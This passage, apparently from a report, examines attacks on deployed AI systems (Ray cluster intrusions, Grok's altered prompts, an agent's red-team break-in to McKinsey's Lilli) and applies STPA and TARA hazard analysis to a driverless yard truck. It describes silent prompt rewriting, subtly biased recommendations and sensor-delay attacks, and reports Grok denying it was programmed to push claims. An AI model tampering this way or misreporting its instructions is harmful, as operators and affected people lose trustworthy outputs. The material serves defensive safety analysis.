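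xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its review process and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. Less than two months later Grok was posting extremist replies. xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, which had brought back a set of old instructions (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The update was live for 16 hours. Wccftech quotes xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. By xAI's account this was a mistake and not an attack, but an intruder who could edit the same code could have produced the same replies.

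A test in 2026 showed how an outsider might make such a change. On 28 February, the security company CodeWall used an autonomous AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the agent gained full read and write access to the production database in less than two hours, without a password. The database held 46.5 million chat messages, 3.68 million passages from documents that Lilli draws on, and 95 system prompts that control how Lilli answers the firm's consultants. The Decoder reports that CodeWall claims an attacker could have rewritten the prompts silently, without changing any code.

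CodeWall did not publish the exact commands, so outsiders must rely partly on its account. McKinsey said it had fixed the flaws within hours and that outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data (D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*). Nobody has reported a changed prompt. D'Angelo describes the case as an ordinary application-security failure that reached an AI system, which supports the view that existing security practice covers the break-in.

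### How strong the sceptics' evidence is

Sceptics say that intruders want computing power and data, not altered predictions. The record mostly agrees with them.

| Case | What the access could have allowed | What was reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ray, 2023–2024 | Changed requests, responses and databases | Mining, theft of password hashes, remote control |
| Ray, 2025 | The same, on very large clusters | Mining, theft of database credentials, loss of workloads |
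| Ray browser flaw, 2026 | Commands on a developer's computer | Exploitation, purpose unknown |
| Triton, 2025 | Full control of a server, including its responses | No exploitation as of August 2025 |
| Grok, May 2025 | Any change to the chatbot's instructions | Altered answers in public |
| Lilli, 2026 | Rewritten prompts and documents | A security test with no reported changes |

The Ray evidence is better than simple silence, because Oligo's researchers could read the history of jobs on compromised clusters and see many of the attackers' commands. Suppose they had examined 300 clusters closely enough to recognise tampering and found none. If each cluster had a different intruder, and 1% of intruders tampered with answers, the chance of finding nothing would be

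0.99³⁰⁰ = 5%.

So tampering would probably be rarer than that. But Oligo Security believes the same attackers were behind many of the 2024 break-ins, so the sample is closer to a handful of groups than to 300 intruders. The job history also records only the jobs attackers submitted to Ray, and probably not everything they typed later over a remote connection. The researchers saw one such connection stay open for 22 hours in 2025.

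The Ray attackers also found their victims by automated scanning, so they usually did not know what a model was for. Because the recorded attacks come mainly from mass scanning, they are weak evidence of what someone who wants to change one particular bank's decisions would do. That person might not even have to break in, because attackers can sell stolen access to others, as Lumelsky and Elbaz note.

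Grok's case is a counterexample to the claim about motives, because whoever changed the prompt did so to control what the chatbot said, with no obvious financial gain. xAI had blamed an employee for a smaller change that February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Staff already have access to the system and understand it, so they don't face the two main obstacles that deter ordinary criminals from altering predictions.

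### When lost computing power is itself a hazard

A miner can cause harm without changing an answer. Suppose a cluster can process 100 requests a second and receives 60. If a miner takes 60% of its capacity, as the 2025 malware aimed to do, the cluster can process only 40, and the queue grows by 20 requests every second. After t seconds, a new request has to wait

(60 − 40) × t / 40 seconds,

which is 30 seconds after one minute. At 30 requests a second there would be no queue, so a quiet cluster can hide a miner much better than a busy one.

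The danger of the wait depends on what the application does in the meantime. If a bank's software approves card payments when the fraud model fails to answer in time, the miner has in effect switched off the fraud check. A hospital model that moves suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's list could tolerate a 30-second wait but not one of several hours. On a moving vehicle, even a hidden one-second delay can be dangerous, as with late lidar scans, but vehicles normally run such models on board, not on a shared cluster.

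Attackers can also stop the service. In Ray 2.53.0 and earlier, a malicious web page that could reach the dashboard could shut down Ray's model-serving component or delete jobs, according to Intruder. The flaw has a medium severity rating of 6.5, but the rating cannot reflect what the service was used for. An operator whose application depends on the model for safety would have reason to treat the flaw as more serious.

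This danger follows from how such systems work, but there is little evidence so far that it has hurt anyone. The Ray reports describe attackers shutting down workloads but mention no resulting accidents.

### Whether the victim would notice

Some of the cryptocurrency miners stayed on the servers for seven months, although their heavy processor use and connections to mining services should have made them easy to find. A company that missed them would be unlikely to spot an altered fraud score from its server statistics, because changing a score uses almost no processing power and needs no connection to a mining service.

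xAI learned of its problem quickly because Grok's answers were public and absurdly off-topic. Suppose the new prompt had told a company's purchasing assistant to rank one supplier slightly higher whenever the offers were close. Each recommendation would look reasonable, and few employees would compare hundreds of them. Asking the model is no help either. When CNBC asked Grok whether it had been programmed to promote the claims, it said no.

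Victims are more likely to notice tampering when they can check the model's output soon afterwards. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can be compared with actual demand within a day, so a large error would stand out. When a model rejects a job application, there may never be a correct answer to compare with its decision. The lack of reported tampering is therefore weaker evidence that none has occurred when a model's outputs are hard to check.

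### Authentication, isolation, attestation and output checks

Since version 2.52.0, Ray can require a secret token to use the dashboard or submit a job. This would have stopped the outsiders who submitted jobs to exposed clusters. But users have to turn it on (GitLab, *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default*, 2025), and in August 2026 Anyscale was still working on making it the default. Ray's developers also warn that the feature does not encrypt traffic, so an eavesdropper on an insecure network could steal the token. Authentication also would not stop an employee with a valid login.

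Isolation keeps strangers from reaching the server. Ray's *Security* guide still puts isolation first and describes tokens as an addition to it. It advises running workloads that must not affect each other on separate clusters, because Ray does not enforce separation between jobs on the same cluster. Anyscale provides a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. But everyone inside the boundary can run code, including an intruder who gets in through a developer's browser.

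McKinsey stored Lilli's prompts in the same database as users' messages, so one flaw exposed both. A company could also isolate prompts in a separate store that the live application can read but not change, and require a second person to approve each edit. The approval step would make it harder for one employee to change a prompt alone, provided that nobody can bypass it, as someone did at xAI.

Attestation lets a server prove which software it has loaded. A security chip or protected part of the processor calculates a hash of the software and signs the hash with a key that an intruder cannot copy. Another computer compares the hash with the approved one before sending requests. A mismatch would expose a modified serving program or an unapproved filter.

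Attestation would not have stopped the Ray miners, because the attackers used genuine Ray software. Ray's developers write that it "faithfully executes code that is passed to it", whether that code is an experiment or malware. Attestation also covers only what the operator chooses to include. If the hash covers the program and the weights but the server fetches its system prompt from a database, someone can change the prompt without changing the attestation result. Adding the prompt to the hash would close this gap, but every edit would then require approval of a new hash. The same method could show users that a live chatbot runs on its published prompt, which they cannot confirm from xAI's promise to publish the text.

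An operator can detect altered outputs without knowing how the intruder got in, by mixing test requests with known answers into the normal traffic. If an intruder alters one answer in 1,000 at random, 500 tests have a 39% chance of detecting at least one altered answer, and 3,000 tests have a 95% chance. But if the intruder alters only one customer's answers, the tests will miss the changes unless they appear to come from that customer.

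For important decisions, a second server can run the same model on the same input and compare the results. This roughly doubles the computation per decision. It works well for fraud scores, which should be almost identical on both servers. Language models often word the same answer differently each time, so the operator has to decide how much difference to allow, and a compromised server could easily favor one supplier slightly without exceeding that limit.

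## How a hazard analysis can find these attacks

A warehouse that runs driverless trucks can't test them against every published attack, and an attacker may use an unpublished one. Its engineers need a procedure that leads them to recognize that a truck might fail to detect a worker, even if none of them has heard of lidar erasure. They can start from a catalogue of attacks, each interface through which data enters the truck, or the losses they want to prevent.

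### Three places to start

An analyst who starts from a catalogue checks which of its entries apply to the truck. This is quick, and each entry describes a method somebody has already worked out, but the analyst can easily miss an attack that has no clear entry, such as lidar erasure.

An analyst who starts from interfaces draws a diagram of the data flows and asks the same questions about each one. Many security teams use Microsoft's STRIDE, which covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Safety engineers often just ask whether data could be missing, wrong or late. The analyst can find a fault this way without knowing how anyone would cause it. But because every data flow gets the same questions, a late maintenance log gets as much attention as a late pedestrian detection, which is more dangerous.

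An analyst can start from losses and work backwards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies this approach to software containing machine learning, and describes going from harms to safety requirements and then to ways of enforcing them. Starting from losses keeps the team's attention on serious faults, but someone still has to think of what could cause them.

A team can combine all three, using the losses to decide which faults matter, the interface questions to find those faults, and the catalogues to identify possible causes.

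### How STPA works

The best-known method that starts from losses is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or program gives an unsafe command or omits a necessary one. This can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

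The analysis has five steps if, like *RL-STPA* (2026), one counts the safety requirements separately:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and decide where the system ends.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out why the controller might act that way.
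5. Write requirements that prevent it.

For the third step, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four possibilities. The controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a safe one too early or too late, or stop a safe one too soon or too late.

The fourth step often leads to the process model, the controller's picture of whatever it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft about to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a signal that the craft has touched down. The computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air, and the craft crashes. The computer followed its rules, but its process model was false, like that of a truck whose lidar wrongly shows an empty lane.

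### What the security extension adds

The security extension, STPA-Sec, keeps these steps, but in the fourth, analysts also ask how someone could deliberately create the false picture. For the spacecraft, they would consider a forged touchdown signal as well as a vibrating leg. Requiring the thrusters to stay on until the altimeter also shows that the spacecraft has reached the ground would help against both.

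*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA-Sec to medical devices that use machine learning. In one example, a glucose meter sends readings to a phone, and a model in the cloud uses them to calculate an insulin dose. The analysis treats every component as a place where an attacker could insert false data. The loss is harm to the patient, and the unsafe command is the wrong dose, whether the attacker altered the Bluetooth link, the phone or the meter.

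Hallajiyan and colleagues say that manufacturers can usually manage the early steps, because they know what the device does and how clinicians use it. The later steps require security knowledge that many developers of medical models lack.

### Threat analysis for road vehicles

Carmakers more often use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the procedure in ISO/SAE 21434. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines it with the hazard analysis in ISO 26262. Both analyses begin with a description of the system, which in this paper is a neural network that interprets camera images.

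The security analysts then list the assets, such as the integrity of the sensor data, and the threats to each. They rate the impact and feasibility of each threat, combine the ratings into a risk level, and decide whether to reduce or accept the risk. Pavlitska and colleagues give the example of a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road. They rate the impact as high because the sticker could cause a crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close. They rate the overall risk as high and recommend training the network to resist such stickers.

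The safety analysts rate the same system by how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether a driver could still regain control. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

The example also shows that a team's starting point can narrow a TARA. Pavlitska and colleagues started from five weaknesses of neural networks, such as poor performance on unfamiliar scenes, and identified six assets. They set aside the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the model's update and training pipeline because the five weaknesses do not directly affect them. An intruder who raised a detection threshold or took over the model server would be attacking an asset they had set aside.

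Pavlitska and colleagues also recommend accepting and monitoring the risk that an attacker delays the detector's output, because they consider this an internal issue that is hard to exploit. Shahriar and colleagues' timing attacks make that rating look optimistic, although those attacks delayed the detector's input rather than its output. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are their own judgement.

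### The yard truck's losses and commands

Suppose a truck drives through a yard at 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h). It detects people with a lidar and a camera, finds its position mainly by GNSS, and downloads a map of lanes and crossings from the warehouse's site-map service. An onboard model server runs the pedestrian detector, a shared clock timestamps the sensor data, and the planner determines when to brake.

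The aim in the warehouse is to prevent injuries and, less urgently, long stoppages. The main hazard is a truck moving towards a person it has not detected. The other hazards are a truck outside its lane and a truck standing still for no reason.

The planner's brake command could be unsafe in four ways:

- It does not brake when a worker is in the lane.
- It brakes hard in an empty lane with another vehicle close behind.
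- It brakes for the worker too late to stop.
- It releases the brakes before the worker has left the lane.

An analyst can now ask how each input could make the planner do one of these things. The table gives one example for each combination of input and fault.

| Input | Falsely present | Missing | Wrong | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | A ghost object stops the truck | A worker's points vanish and the lane looks empty | A worker appears 10 metres too far away | A worker appears where he was a second ago |
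| Camera link | A replayed video shows an empty lane | The truck has only its lidar to detect people | An altered image hides a worker | The software pairs an old image with a new lidar scan |
| GNSS | The truck accepts a position under a roof where no real signal reaches | The position estimate drifts | The truck steers out of its lane | The truck reaches a crossing before its software expects to |
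| Clock | An extra time message makes the clock jump | The sensors' clocks drift apart | The software matches the wrong scans and images | A delayed time message sets the clock slow |
| Site-map service | An invented lane runs across a walkway | A crossing disappears and the truck does not slow down | A crossing is several metres out of place | Yesterday's map omits a new walkway |
| Model server | The truck stops for a person who does not exist | The planner treats no answer as an empty lane | The server reports an empty lane | The worker's detection arrives after the truck should have braked |

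"Missing" includes complete silence and a gap in data that otherwise looks normal. The analyst should consider each case separately, because the truck's monitoring is much more likely to detect complete silence.

The table leaves out the causes, innocent or malicious, and analysts can add them later without changing the entries.

### From three entries to three tests

The next table follows three of the entries from a cause to a test.

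| | Lidar points missing | Crossing missing from the map | Detection late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible cause | Laser at the fence | False entry in the map database | Overloaded model server |
| Unsafe action | The planner does not brake | The planner keeps its speed past parked trailers | The planner brakes too late |
| Harm | The truck hits a worker in its lane | The truck hits a worker who steps out between trailers | The truck hits a worker it has detected |
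| Safety requirement | Stop if the camera detects a person, whatever the lidar reports; slow down if part of the lane returns no lidar points | Slow down wherever something blocks the view, even if the map shows no crossing | Brake if the newest detector output is more than 0.6 seconds old |
| Test | Delete a dummy's points from the live lidar data as the truck approaches | Remove a crossing from a test map and pull a dummy out from behind a trailer | Delay the detector's output by increasing amounts as a dummy steps out |

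Lidar normally returns points from the ground as well as from people, so a gap in the points from the lane can be a warning. Wet ground can cause gaps too, so the truck would sometimes slow down unnecessarily. The gap check would also miss an attack that scatters false points across the lane, so the truck still needs the camera.

The limit of 0.6 seconds comes from the stopping distance. If the truck can first see a worker at distance d, travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration a, then

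maximum age = (d − v² / (2 × a)) / v − t,

where t is the time that the rest of the system needs to react. If a worker steps out from behind a trailer 8 metres ahead, the truck decelerates at 2 metres per second squared and t is 0.4 seconds, the truck needs 4 metres to brake. The other 4 metres give it one second, of which 0.6 seconds remain for the detector's output to arrive. At 2 metres per second, the limit would be 3.1 seconds, so slowing down makes the truck much more tolerant of delays.

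The planner needs its own timer to measure the age of detections. If it relied on timestamps from the shared clock, an attacker who falsified that clock could make old detections look new.

### What the two MITRE catalogues would have prompted

The same 24 entries can illustrate what an analyst might have found by searching MITRE's catalogues. In the next table, a catalogue gets credit only if one of its techniques describes the fault clearly enough for an analyst who had not already thought of it to find it there. The technique does not have to describe the effect on the truck.

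| Input | Falsely present | Missing | Wrong | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Camera link | ATT&CK | Both | Both | Neither |
| GNSS | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Clock | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Site-map service | ATT&CK | ATT&CK | ATT&CK | Neither |
| Model server | Both | Both | Both | ATLAS |

ATLAS alone would have prompted 6 entries, ATT&CK alone 9, and the two together 10. ATT&CK covers stored and transmitted data well because it includes the Data Manipulation technique. ATLAS covers the model server well because it includes techniques for overloading an AI service with requests, submitting inputs that maximise its decision time, and sending "chaff" data that causes extra detections.

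These marks are judgements, and they cover only some of ATT&CK's more than 800 techniques and sub-techniques. A generous analyst might accept the broad ATLAS technique Physical Environment Access as covering false, missing or wrong lidar and GNSS data, and treat clock messages as transmitted data, which would raise the total to 19. The remaining five all involve late data, which suggests that a catalogue search is most likely to miss delays. Searching CAPEC as well would help with GPS spoofing.

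This illustration does not measure how well any method performs. Asking four questions about six inputs will always produce 24 entries, and these examples draw on already published attacks. A real team might leave the clock off its diagram and never ask about it.

### Studies that compare what analysts found

The most relevant experiment on STPA predates most work on AI systems. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) asked 21 students to write safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The experiment compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which asks how each component could fail, and fault tree analysis (FTA), which works backwards from a known accident.

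| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took the longest but still found slightly more requirements per hour, about 23% of the total compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for FTA. That total includes only requirements reported by at least one group, so it may omit important ones. The students worked in three groups of seven and each group used each method once, so each average comes from only three group reports, and none of the tasks involved an attacker.

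*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared two threat-analysis methods. One industrial team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a version that concentrates on the most serious threats. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13, but 15 of STRIDE's lacked enough detail to assess. That left 12 correct threats for STRIDE, 4 of them high-priority, and 13 for eSTRIDE, 8 of them high-priority. Only one team used each method, so the difference could easily come from the people. The result still shows why the number of threats in a report is a poor basis for choosing a method.

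Other results give little guidance. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated a comparison in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* because earlier experiments had been inconclusive. They note that practitioners have little evidence to help them choose a technique. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found more threats with attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller steps, than with misuse cases, which describe how someone might abuse a system. The difference was not statistically significant.

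Recent work on AI systems mostly demonstrates new methods. For example, Hallajiyan and colleagues built SAMD, a tool that automates part of STPA-Sec. They tried it on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, including an insulin-dose calculator and software that examines retinal images. The tool retrieved 165 published software flaws and selected 57 that might allow false data to reach the model. The researchers checked these 57 by hand and found that 36 were relevant.

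The tool then wrote an attack scenario for each of the 36, and two other language models judged whether every step was correct. Hallajiyan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.3%. That average weights each device equally, although one device accounted for 17 scenarios and all the errors. Weighting each scenario equally gives about 32 correct out of 36, or 89%.

They estimate that manual analysis of the retinal software would take 5.5 hours and report that the tool took about three minutes. Their formula for the tool's running time gives nearly nine minutes, which is still far less than the manual estimate. They did not ask human analysts to examine the same devices independently, so the study can't show what the tool missed.

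SAMD also depends on databases of known software flaws. It can look for information about electromagnetic interference, but the public documents for the five devices contained none. A laser or radio attack that exploits how a sensor works may have no entry in such a database, so automating STPA-Sec this way brings back one of the main weaknesses of starting from a catalogue.

No published experiment appears to have compared separate teams looking for false-data attacks on the same AI system, with some starting from catalogues and others from interfaces or losses. The case for starting from losses therefore depends mainly on reasoning, worked examples and small experiments on other problems.

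### Too many combinations

A reasonable objection is that the analysis grows too quickly. Six inputs with four faults each give 24 entries, but two inputs may fail together. The 15 possible pairs, each with 16 combinations of faults, add 240 entries, and sets of three add another 1,280. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts even without this complication.

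A team can start with single faults and then ask which second fault would defeat each safety requirement. The truck's protection against missing lidar points relies partly on the camera, so the team should consider an attacker who interferes with both, but need not pair the missing points with every fault in the site map. If each of the 24 entries relied on one backup input, checking only such pairs would add 96 combinations instead of 240.

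The team should also look for any single point of access that affects several inputs. Someone who controls the clock can disturb the timing of both the lidar and the camera, and an intruder on the truck's network may reach both the camera link and the map. Treating the resulting faults as independent would make a combined attack seem much less likely than it is.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts of STPA. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios so that reviewers can find gaps. A reviewer still has to check whether an automatically generated scenario could happen on that particular truck.

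### Ranking attacks without a probability

Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate how often a lidar fails, but they have no similar records for predicting when someone will attack it. An attacker can also respond to the defences by choosing whichever route the engineers considered least likely. STPA does not solve this prediction problem because, as *RL-STPA* notes, it examines worst cases.

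TARA replaces probability with feasibility, which is more practical but still involves judgement. Two people could rate each threat separately and then discuss where they disagreed, as Zhang and colleagues did when drawing their graphs of how errors spread.

Ranking entries by severity of harm and then by the access an attacker needs may be enough for a yard. All three entries carried through to tests could injure someone. The missing lidar points would come first, because an attacker could cause them from outside the fence. The missing crossing requires access to the map service, and deliberately delaying the detector probably requires access to the truck's computers. The ranking should change if someone publishes an easier attack or connects the model server to the internet.

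The warehouse can also estimate how often innocent causes produce the same fault. If the model server becomes overloaded once a month on its own, the 0.6-second rule is worth having even if nobody ever attacks the truck. This estimate is only a minimum for how often the fault will occur, because an attacker could cause it more often.

### Who is responsible for each input

Safety engineers may treat a laser attack as a security problem, while the security team may treat a missed pedestrian as a detector problem. Each team can do its own job well and still leave the hazard to the other. After a joint analysis reveals this gap, someone still has to fix it.

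Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies supply the system. Hallajiyan and colleagues explain that patients or healthcare staff often connect a medical model to other manufacturers' meters and cameras after its developer has sold it. The developer may still be liable for a wrong treatment if it failed to anticipate false data from those devices. With cars, by contrast, they say one manufacturer typically integrates the device and its cloud software. Yard trucks may be closer to the medical case, because the lidar could come from one company, the driving software from another and the map from the warehouse.

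A practical answer is to make one person the owner of each input. The owner of the map, for example, would decide what the truck should do if the map were false, missing, wrong or late, and would have the tests repeated after each change. The owner need not be a security expert but must be able to get help from both teams and delay a release if a test fails.

The two teams' requirements can also conflict. A security engineer may want the truck to reject every command without a valid signature, while a safety engineer wants an emergency stop to work even if the signing system has failed. The teams might agree that the truck should accept an unsigned command only if it is a command to stop. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes work by Pereira and colleagues that combines STPA with NIST SP 800-30, a US guide to assessing security risks, to detect such conflicts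 automatically.

That choice would let a vandal stop the trucks, but in a yard a delay is usually much less serious than an injury. Someone should investigate repeated stops, and the truck should save its raw sensor data so that they can look for the cause.

The truck can respond without first identifying the cause, which fits the separation of effects from causes in *SAFE and Secure*. If the camera detects a worker and the lidar does not, the truck can stop, and engineers can investigate why the sensors disagreed afterward.
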